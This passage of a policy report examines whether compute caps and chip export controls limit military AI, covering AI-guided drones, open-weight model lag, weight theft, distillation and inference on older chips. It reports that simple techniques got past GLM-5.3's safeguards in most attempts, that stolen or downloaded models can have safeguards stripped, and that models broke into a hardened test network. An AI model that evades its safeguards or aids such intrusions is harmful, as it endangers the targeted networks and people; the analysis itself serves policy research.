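Still, the best-documented cases of drones choosing their own targets involve Orins. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station and that onboard software then selected the exact target, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that the drones in these attacks had no antennas, so nobody could have steered them. Bondar reports that V2Us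 recovered in late 2025 had no modem either. A TX2 might be able to run the same software at a lower frame rate or resolution, but nobody has publicly tested this.

The Zaporizhzhia drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Target recognition alone doesn't help a drone avoid obstacles, and software that also estimates distances and plans a path would need more computing.

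### Training a detector

Training one of these models also takes very little computing. Training the small YOLOv5 from scratch takes about 300 passes through a public set of 118,000 labelled photographs. If processing a photograph in each pass takes three times the arithmetic of a single detection, the total is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The language-model pre-training run worked out earlier takes over three million times as much. YOLOv5's developer says training the small model takes about two days on one V100, a 12 nm chip, which implies that the chip runs at about 8 per cent of its peak.

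A military would normally start from the finished model and fine-tune it on its own pictures. The V100 would make 100 passes through 10,000 images in about an hour and a half. A TX2 running at the same fraction of its peak speed would take five or six days.

Preparing the images takes longer. If each image contains five objects and a person needs ten seconds to draw and label a box around each one, labeling 10,000 images takes about 140 hours, plus the time to collect them. The images also go out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage or welds cages onto its tanks. Bondar describes a Russian product, Mushtra-E, that retrains detectors on imagery from the user's own drones and comes in a version for units in the field. Bondar also argues that companies selling to both civilian and military customers do better at AI partly because they have more data. Simulation may ease the data shortage.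 A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone's software had learned to track objects in virtual reality.

### What limits on computing could change

A cap on training compute would not affect these weapons unless it were millions of times lower than the compute used to train a large language model, and a cap that low would also restrict student projects. Limits on data-centre chips don't affect them either, because the model runs on board the weapon.

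Export controls on Jetson modules are the most plausible way to restrict their military use, but they have worked badly so far. Shilov (2026) notes in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that US rules control AI accelerators but not hardware that can run models locally. Nvidia doesn't sell in Russia, but resellers elsewhere sell Jetsons widely. According to The Insider, the module in the S-71M missile was made in March 2025, years after the main sanctions on Russia began.

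If tighter controls cut off the Orin, Russian designers could use stocks of older modules or a 28 nm chip from a country willing to make one. A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 1,300 chips of 50 mm², perhaps 1,000 of them usable, so 100 wafers would supply 100,000 drones. Large 28 nm factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month, so inspectors would struggle to notice such an order. The drones might recognise targets later, carry fewer sensors or need a person to pick the target, but they could still finish an attack under jamming. Bresnick's concession that computer vision doesn't necessarily need advanced chips therefore looks right for this class of weapon, though the language models that armed forces run in data centres need far more computing.

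## Can a state get a capable model without training one?

The easiest way for a state to get a capable model without training one is to download it. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones, which companies rent out but don't share, by about four months in general ability and four to seven months in cyberattack. The lag matters most in cyberattack, where an attack on a well-defended network can fail because the model is a few months behind. A state could also steal a closed model's weights, or distil the model by training another one on its answers. A treaty could limit distillation because it involves training, but distillation needs so little computing that the cap would have to be very low.

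### Downloading a model

A download gives the state the complete weights. Besides running and adapting the copy beyond the developer's control, the owner can strip out its safeguards, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.)

Downloading a model also saves a state a great deal of computing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that several leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is somewhat less than the pre-training run calculated earlier.

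The remaining cost is running the model, and the largest open models are very big. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 V100s. On modern chips, though, open models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack, so its low price partly reflects weaker performance.

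The supply of open models also depends on companies continuing to publish them. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as online services. The Chinese government could probably get the unreleased weights by asking, but most other governments could not. A state that downloads a foreign model also has to trust its developer, because nobody can reliably check billions of weights for planted behaviour.

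### How far behind the open models are

Several groups have measured the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates, most of which use an index that combines scores from many tests. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* applies a version of the index to cyber tests alone. AISI ran its own cyber tests, and The Decoder reports on a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks.

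| What the researchers compared | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, open models of any size (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, models that fit on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| Cyber skills and simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills (The Decoder) | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

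The general figure may be out of date. It is an average for the first months of 2026, when the gap was about 8 index points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the leading models in April, scored about 159. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so open models would have had to gain 15 points in under seven months to keep the gap from widening.

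The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public questions. A military's own tasks are more like a private test, so the longer lag is probably the better estimate for those tasks.

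The newest evidence suggests that open models have kept up with closed ones in cyber. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was four to five months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in cyber when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

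The figure for a single graphics card matters most to an owner of old hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that sold for under $2,500, could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often optimise small models for particular tests. Epoch AI's later scores fit the same range. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026, about eleven months after the best closed models reached that level with Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

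The RTX 5090 is a modern chip from the 5 nm family, so this doesn't prove that chips made on older nodes can do the same. But it has 32 gigabytes of memory, the same as the larger version of the 12 nm V100. A model that fits on the RTX 5090 will usually fit on that version too, but it will run more slowly.

### Stealing a closed model

Of the three routes, only theft could give a state the best closed model itself, with no lag. The state would still need enough chips to run a very large model, and engineers to replace the software the company uses to serve it. It would also get no updates.

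The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. It defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. It concludes that protecting weights against those states would take much more investment over several years. Companies have since improved their security, but not necessarily to that standard. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state programmes.

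The best-documented losses of model weights are leaks by people who had legitimate access. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage, but that case concerned designs for AI chips and data centres rather than a model. None of these cases shows a state stealing a frontier model, but known cases are a poor guide to how often that happens, because a government that succeeded would keep quiet and the company might never notice.

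### Distilling a model from its answers

Distilling a strong model means training a weaker one on its answers. The developer needs thousands or millions of these answers, but not the strong model's weights. The resulting model is usually good at the kinds of task that the prompts covered and less reliable at others. The weaker model must be a competent language model before this training, so a state would normally start with a downloaded one.

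In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models distilled from its large R1 model. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with R1. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, which is about twenty times larger. Competition mathematics has clear right answers, which probably makes it easier to distil than skills such as judging intelligence reports.

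A rough calculation shows how little computing this takes. Suppose that each example was 5,000 tokens long and that DeepSeek went through the whole set twice:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (800,000 × 5,000 × 2) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4,000 times as much compute as distilling another model into it with 4 billion tokens of answers. The sixteen H100s that a Chinese military laboratory asked for in 2025 could finish the distillation in about three days. If the state had to buy the answers, they would cost $100,000 at $25 per million tokens.

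A treaty that limits training can cover distillation, which is a form of training, but a cap designed to stop frontier models will usually be too high to stop it. Even if the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, several times less than recent open models took to train, DeepSeek's distillation run would have used less than 1/600 of it. A cap low enough to stop that run would also stop a lot of ordinary fine-tuning, and inspectors would have to detect a job that sixteen chips can finish in a few days.

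Companies that own strong models can make distillation harder. Some now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full text is the most useful part for training an imitator. They can also close suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three and has argued for tighter chip controls, so it benefits if the accusation is believed, though only Anthropic can see its own logs.

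If the accusation is right, the short lag of open models behind closed ones depends partly on access to the closed ones, and the lag might grow if companies got better at blocking distillation. But a state can also distill a model it has downloaded, and no company can cut off its access to that model. In this way, the state can turn a model that needs dozens of old chips into one that needs a single chip.

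### What a few months are worth in cyber operations

OpenAI's models became much better at breaking into a well-defended network within one generation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 attempts that ran to the end. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168.

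A real target would be harder in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, and no defenders were watching the network. A state that stole the weights could also remove the safeguards, so testing without them is still relevant to theft. The lack of defenders matters more, because a competent security team would have time to notice a 15-hour attack.

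Open models haven't reached this level. In AISI's comparison, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest network, which is presumably Zero Energy. So in December 2026 a state that relied on downloaded models could beat moderately protected networks, while the owners of the best closed models could beat a hardened one. If the usual lag holds, an open model will beat a hardened network by the middle of 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because its July estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the biggest recent jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated some of them.

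Attackers, however, are doing well with the open models they already have. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country's organisations on cyber defence, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. According to the FBI, both state-sponsored groups and criminals use Artex, the most prominent of these hacking tools.

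Speed can be valuable even without a new method. In a controlled test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser after the developers had published them but before users received the update. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already found the flaws and the model discovered no new ones, but it made the period before an update more dangerous.

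GLM-5.3 also shows how little an open model's safeguards restrict a determined user. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but AISI also reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of other open models.

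The NCSC's November findings and the Zero Energy result are compatible because they concern different kinds of target. The NCSC described real attacks, mostly on organisations with forgotten keys and unpatched servers, where a cheap model that can run continuously is enough. Zero Energy resembles the networks that armed forces most want to enter and that other armed forces defend best. A week after the NCSC's post on open models, its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress at the frontier changes the risk for every organisation. A state with a downloaded model can therefore cause plenty of trouble for hospitals, suppliers and local governments, but there is much weaker evidence that it could break into a hardened military system.

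### How a copy ages while rivals keep training

A copied model stays as good at translating and summarising as it was, but it falls behind as other models improve. That matters mainly in contests, where the result also depends on the other side's model. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a state that downloaded a model 8 points behind the frontier and kept using it would be 22 points behind a year later. If the frontier instead advanced all year at the pace it set from April to November 2026, the gap would be about 35 points.

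The length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would take, has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, according to a study reported by The Decoder. In the same study, open models lag the best closed models by about 5.7 months. A newly downloaded open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can, and a copy downloaded a year ago can handle tasks about an eighth as long.

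As a copied model ages, it also uses chips less efficiently than newer models do. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five to ten times a year for frontier models, because of competition, better hardware and better software. After two years, a rival with up-to-date models might pay 25 to 100 times less for the same work. Only part of that saving comes from better models, but that part matters a lot to a state with slow chips.

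All this assumes that the state keeps using its first copy. In practice it can download a newer model every few months, at almost no cost, and stay roughly the same distance behind the frontier. A stolen model is harder to replace. It starts level with the frontier, but if training continues and current lags hold, a free download will match it within four to ten months, depending on the task.

### How a copy ages under a freeze

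If a treaty stopped everyone from training better models, existing copies would not fall further behind. A model 8 points behind the best one on the day of the freeze would still be 8 points behind ten years later. Copies already on military servers would keep their relative value, and inspectors could not recall them.

A freeze on training would also make theft more attractive. A stolen model now gives a head start of months, but that lead would last as long as the treaty did. States with only open models would stay behind for just as long, since they could no longer wait for a better one to be released. Governments would have good reason to collect every useful model before the treaty took effect, and companies would need to guard their closed models for much longer than they do today.

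A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, so it would still gradually fall behind on new equipment, slang and software, although its owner could supply recent documents or fine-tune it cheaply. Cyber defenders would run the same frozen models on their own systems and fix the vulnerabilities they found. An attacker's copy would then find fewer vulnerabilities in old software, but new software would keep introducing more.

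A cap on computing is also weaker than a complete freeze, because researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if an open model took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the cap of 10²⁴, developers could legally train an equally good one after about eleven months. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model as good as GPT-5 would come within the cap a little over two years after GPT-5's release. Old copies would then lose value much as they do now, only later. Progress would probably be slower than this under a treaty, since researchers test many of their ideas in large training runs, which the cap would forbid. But to keep abilities from rising, a treaty would have to lower the cap over time or restrict the research.

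A frozen model can do more if its owner lets it work for longer. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete cyber tasks of about 3.1 hours when researchers allowed it two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when they allowed ten million. At the recent rate of progress, developers would need about ten months of new training to get the same improvement. Under a freeze on training, if two states had identical copies of a model, the one whose chips could generate five times as many tokens would therefore be better at hacking.

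## What limits an older chip when it runs a language model?

When an older chip writes text with a language model, its speed usually depends on how fast it can read the model's weights from memory, but when it processes a long input, its speed depends on how fast it can do arithmetic. Older chips are much further behind new ones in arithmetic than in memory speed, so they fall further behind when processing long inputs than when writing text. They also have less memory, so a large model needs many of them working together.

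### Prefill and decode

A language model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole input together. It fetches a block of weights from memory, applies it to every token of the input, and then fetches the next block. If the input is a 2,000-token report, the chip uses each weight 2,000 times per read. Reading the weights takes much less time than the arithmetic, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

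In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read all the weights again, and it uses each weight for just one multiplication and one addition. The arithmetic circuits finish almost at once and then sit idle until more weights arrive.

Tests in *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) show that prefill depends little on memory speed. On an A100, four Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters used more than 70 per cent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed once the input passed about 4,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, they used less than 1 per cent of its memory bandwidth. Decode, by contrast, depends mainly on memory speed. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study from Nvidia, calculates that a chip decoding for only a few users has at most 1 per cent of its arithmetic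 circuits busy.

### The ceiling for one user

Because the chip has to read every active weight once per token, its memory bandwidth puts a ceiling on decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 16 gigabytes, all of which the chip reads from memory for each token it generates. The V100 reads 900 gigabytes per second, according to NVIDIA's datasheet (2019), so it can generate at most 56 tokens per second with this model. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, according to NVIDIA, so it can generate at most 209. People read about 5 or 6 tokens per second, so either chip is fast enough for one reader.

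### Serving several users at once

A chip can serve more people without reading the weights more often. The software groups requests into a batch, and the chip uses each weight for every request in the batch before fetching the next one. Once the batch is so large that the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, each extra request slows down all the others.

That batch size follows from two datasheet figures. At 16 bits a weight takes up 2 bytes, and each request needs 2 FLOP from it, so a batch of 50 requests needs 50 FLOP for each byte the chip reads. Arithmetic becomes the limit when this number reaches the chip's own ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth:

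- V100: (125 × 10¹²) ÷ (900 × 10⁹) ≈ 139 requests
- H100: (989 × 10¹²) ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 295 requests

The H100 figure is half of the 1,979 TFLOPS that Nvidia advertises. Nvidia's number assumes that some of the weights are zero, as do its figures for the Orin modules. The thresholds are approximate because H100s usually reach only 80 to 85 per cent of their peak, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers.

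| | V100 (12 nm) | H100 (5 nm family) | H100's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 16 bits | 125 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 7.9 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 3.7 times |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 80 GB | 5 or 2.5 times |
| Batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 139 | 295 | |

The H100 is about 8 times as fast as the V100 in prefill, but only 3.7 times as fast in decode when both chips serve the same batch of up to 139 requests. With larger batches, the H100's advantage in decode grows, until it is 8 times as fast at 295 requests.

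Older chips have this advantage because chip designers have added arithmetic faster than bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17 times. Some newer chips have no more bandwidth than a V100. Google's TPU v5e, released in 2023, has 16 gigabytes of memory and reads about 820 gigabytes per second.

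### A 70-billion-parameter model on V100s

A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, which nine 16-gigabyte V100s can hold with 4 gigabytes to spare. In practice the owner would want more room, so suppose there are sixteen chips.

The simplest arrangement is a chain, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. Meta's Llama 70B models have 80 layers, so each chip holds five. The first chip computes its five layers and passes the result to the second, and so on to the end. Only one chip at a time is working on any one user's token, so that user waits while 140 gigabytes of weights are read at the speed of a single V100:

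900 ÷ 140 ≈ 6.4 tokens per second

Adding chips to the chain doesn't raise this ceiling, because each chip does less work but the token has to pass through more of them. The idle chips can process other users' requests, which raises total output, but each user still gets at most about 6 tokens per second. That is roughly reading speed, which is fine for a short answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take 26 minutes.

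Chips working in a chain need very little communication. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s and wrote software that can spread a 70-billion-parameter Llama model over 80 of them, with one layer on each. The links between chips had to carry only about 3 gigabytes per second. Even a V100 in an ordinary expansion slot has a link that can carry 32 gigabytes per second.

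The alternative is to split every layer across all sixteen chips, which engineers call tensor parallelism. Each chip reads its own sixteenth of the weights at the same time as the others, so their bandwidths add up:

16 × 900 ÷ 140 ≈ 103 tokens per second

The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer, and none can continue until all have finished. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, or 240 per token for this model. Reading the weights takes 9.7 milliseconds per token, and exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each would add only 0.4 milliseconds. At 10 microseconds each, the maximum speed drops to about 82 tokens per second, and at 50 microseconds to about 46.

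The messages between chips are small, about 16 kilobytes per user, so the delay in starting each one matters more than the link's bandwidth. Ma and Patterson make this point about decode in general, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that these delays are a main reason companies don't serve models much faster. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* puts the practical limit for simple splitting at about 8 to 16 chips. Nvidia's HGX-2 server joins sixteen V100s with fast links, but an owner with eight-chip servers would also need a fast network between servers.

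An owner can combine the two methods by splitting layers within a group of chips and chaining the groups together:

| Arrangement of sixteen V100s | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|
| Chain of sixteen single chips | 6 tokens per second |
| Chain of four groups of four | 26 |
| Chain of two groups of eight | 51 |
| Every layer split across all sixteen | 103 |

Two H100s can also hold this model, and splitting the layers between them gives a ceiling of 48 tokens per second. Sixteen V100s in two groups of eight are therefore about as fast for one user, but their combined power limit is 4,800 watts, compared with 1,400 watts for the two H100s.

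The V100's disadvantage also depends on the job. Sixteen V100s working at peak speed, with every layer split across them, could read a 10,000-token document in 0.7 seconds and write a 500-token summary in 4.9 seconds. Sixteen H100s would need 0.09 and 1.3 seconds, so they would be about 4 times as fast overall. If the model only had to read the document and say whether it was worth an analyst's time, the H100s would be nearly 8 times as fast. Older chips therefore lag less at translating and drafting than at sorting intercepted text.

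### Memory for long inputs

The weights aren't the only thing in memory. For each token it has processed, the model keeps two sets of numbers per layer, called keys and values, which it consults when it writes later tokens. Without this store (the key-value cache), the chip would have to process the whole text again for every new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size at 16 bits as:

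2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so it needs about a third of a megabyte of memory per token to store them. A 4,000-token conversation takes up 1.3 gigabytes, and a 128,000-token conversation takes up 43 gigabytes.

Sixteen 16-gigabyte V100s have 116 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for about 86 conversations of 4,000 tokens but only two of 128,000. Memory therefore runs out before the batch reaches the 139 requests needed to use all the chips' arithmetic capacity in decode. With the 32-gigabyte version, about 277 of the shorter conversations would fit.

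The chips also have to read each user's keys and values for every new token, and unlike the weights, these can't be shared among users. Reading a V100's full 16 gigabytes of memory takes 18 milliseconds. If the sixteen chips split every layer, each of the 86 users would get at most 56 tokens per second, or about 4,800 in total.

A chain generates far fewer tokens per second with the same memory. To keep all sixteen chips busy, the software has to divide the 86 conversations into sixteen groups of about five, each at a different point in the chain. Each reading of the weights then serves about five users instead of 86, and the total falls to about 500 tokens per second. The main advantage of a chain is that it works with cheap, slow links. Cao and colleagues prefer chains partly because V100s are less short of bandwidth than newer chips. This is true relative to their arithmetic speed, but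 a V100 with five requests in its batch still spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

Newer models need less memory for each conversation. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compression in DeepSeek's models makes the key-value cache up to ten times smaller than in the original design. The compression is part of the model, so it works on any chip.

### Mixture-of-experts models

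Most of the largest open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

R1's design needs a lot of memory but reads little of it per token. At 16 bits, R1 takes up 1.34 terabytes, enough to fill 42 32-gigabyte V100s. Generating a token for one user requires reading only 74 gigabytes of that, so a chain of V100s could generate at most about 12 tokens per second. That is about twice the maximum speed of the 70-billion-parameter model, even though R1 is nearly ten times as large.

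Batching helps less, because different users' tokens go to different experts. R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so in a batch of 32 users each expert handles one token on average. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate that the batch must therefore be 32 times as large to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The required batch size rises from 139 to about 4,400 on the V100 and from 295 to about 9,400 on the H100.

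Only very large services have that many simultaneous users. DeepSeek spreads the model over 144 chips and serves thousands of people at once, which uses about 20 to 25 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Yuan and Long put the figure for a single server with eight H100s at about 0.6 per cent. A headquarters with a few dozen users would therefore pay for H100 arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decode. It would still benefit from the H100's bandwidth, and from needing fewer chips and fewer links between them.

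### Number formats and quantisation

The V100 was the first Nvidia chip with tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying blocks of numbers. Its tensor cores accept only one format, 16-bit FP16. Later chips added others, including BF16 and 8-bit whole numbers on the A100 and FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, on the H100 (NVIDIA, 2022). The H100 does arithmetic twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using them increases its speed advantage over the V100 in prefill from 8 times to 16 times.

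Developers publish many recent models in BF16, which covers a far wider range of numbers than FP16. Converting the weights to FP16 usually works, but some models produce intermediate results above 65,504, the largest number FP16 can hold, and the software must do those steps at 32 bits. The V100's peak at 32 bits is 15.7 TFLOPS, an eighth of its tensor-core speed.

These gaps come from the V100's design rather than its process node. Nvidia's T4, also a 12 nm chip, has 8-bit tensor cores, and Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, used 8-bit integers. A country designing a new chip for an older factory could include whichever number formats it wanted.

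The most useful software method for an older chip is to quantise only the weights. The owner stores each weight in 4 bits, and the chip expands it to 16 just before using it. This shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 gigabytes to about 35, which fits on three 16-gigabyte V100s, and raises the maximum speed of a chain from 6 to 26 tokens per second. Patel and Singh say that one such method, GPTQ, loses very little accuracy at 3 or 4 bits and needs only a few hours of GPU time for a 175-billion-parameter model.

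Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't speed up prefill, because the chip still does the same number of 16-bit multiplications. For the same reason, arithmetic becomes the limit at a smaller batch, about 35 requests on a V100. To speed up prefill, the owner would have to quantise the intermediate results too and multiply 8-bit numbers directly, which the V100's tensor cores can't do.

| Method | What it does | On a V100 |
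|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Cuts the memory and reading for weights to about a quarter | Works |
| Prefix caching | Keeps the keys and values of a text, so the chip needn't process it again | Works |
| Speculative decoding | A small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them together | Works |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Doubles peak arithmetic speed | Tensor cores lack it |
| Structured sparsity | Skips weights set to zero | Tensor cores lack it, but few language models use it |
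| FlashAttention 2 and 3 | Speed up the handling of long inputs | Official versions need an A100 or newer |

Prefix caching is especially valuable on older chips because it avoids prefill, where they are weakest. If fifty officers ask questions about the same manual, the chips have to process the manual only once. An owner with a few modern chips could also use them for prefill and leave decode to the V100s. The modern chips would then have to send the keys and values to the V100s. For a 10,000-token document with Llama 3 70B, that is about 3.3 gigabytes, which takes roughly a quarter of a second to send on a 100-gigabit network.

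### Energy

At peak speed, the H100 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per watt as the V100. That is close to the long-run trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, where energy efficiency doubled about every three years. The H100's memory bandwidth per watt is only 1.6 times the V100's. Dividing each chip's power limit by its bandwidth gives 333 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte for the V100 and 209 for the H100.

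An older chip's energy disadvantage is therefore smaller in decode than in prefill, if both chips serve batches of the same size. In practice the H100 can fit more users in a batch, so it generates more tokens each time it reads the weights. Real differences can be much larger than these ratios. Cao and colleagues estimate that running a 70-billion-parameter model on their V100s causes over 40 times the carbon emissions per token of running it on current hardware.

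### What changes at 28 nm

The process node mainly affects how fast a chip does arithmetic and how much energy that takes. Bandwidth and capacity depend more on the memory beside the processor, which other factories make on their own processes. The V100 has four stacks of second-generation HBM and the H100 has five of the third generation, and each newer stack can be more than twice as fast. *SPAD* (2025) simulated a version of the H100 with less arithmetic capacity and smaller caches. The simulated chip kept 97 per cent of the H100's decode speed on average with 36 per cent less chip area, and fell behind only with batches of about 256 or more.

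This suggests that a 28 nm chip with good memory could decode reasonably well. Chips at this node can use stacked memory (HBM), as AMD showed in 2015 with a 28 nm graphics card whose memory supplied 512 gigabytes per second, though it held only 4 gigabytes. Getting the memory may be harder than making the processor. TSMC now restricts some Chinese designers to 28 and 40 nm chips, and they reportedly can't get HBM with them. Ordinary server memory is far slower. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a standard DDR5 module supplies 51 gigabytes per second and takes nearly ten times as much energy to read each byte as the latest HBM. Matching a V100's bandwidth would take about 18 such modules.

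Skymizer's HTX-301 is a 28 nm chip designed around this kind of memory. Yuan and Long describe a card costing about $19,000, with eight of the chips and 512 gigabytes of DDR5, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits. Yuan works for the company ByteFuture, and the paper argues for the product, so its figures need independent testing. The card is specified to read 819 gigabytes per second from memory, nearly as much as a V100, and to draw 328 watts. If its eight chips split every layer, it could generate at most 23 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. But it has only about 29 TFLOPS, less than a quarter of a V100's. Someone who gave that model a 10,000-token report would wait at least 48 seconds for the first word of the answer.

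## How well do 12 and 14 nm chips run language models, and at what cost?

Chips made on a 12 nm process can run language models with 8 or even 70 billion parameters, and a defence ministry could easily afford the running costs. In a year-long trial with second-hand V100s, the electricity for a million tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 12 cents to a dollar at American prices. H100s did the same work with far fewer chips and roughly a ninth of the electricity or less. But chips designed only to run models do much better than the V100 on the same manufacturing processes, so the V100 results understate what a new 12 or 14 nm chip could do. Makers of such chips may find memory harder to get than processors.

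### A year with 128 used V100s

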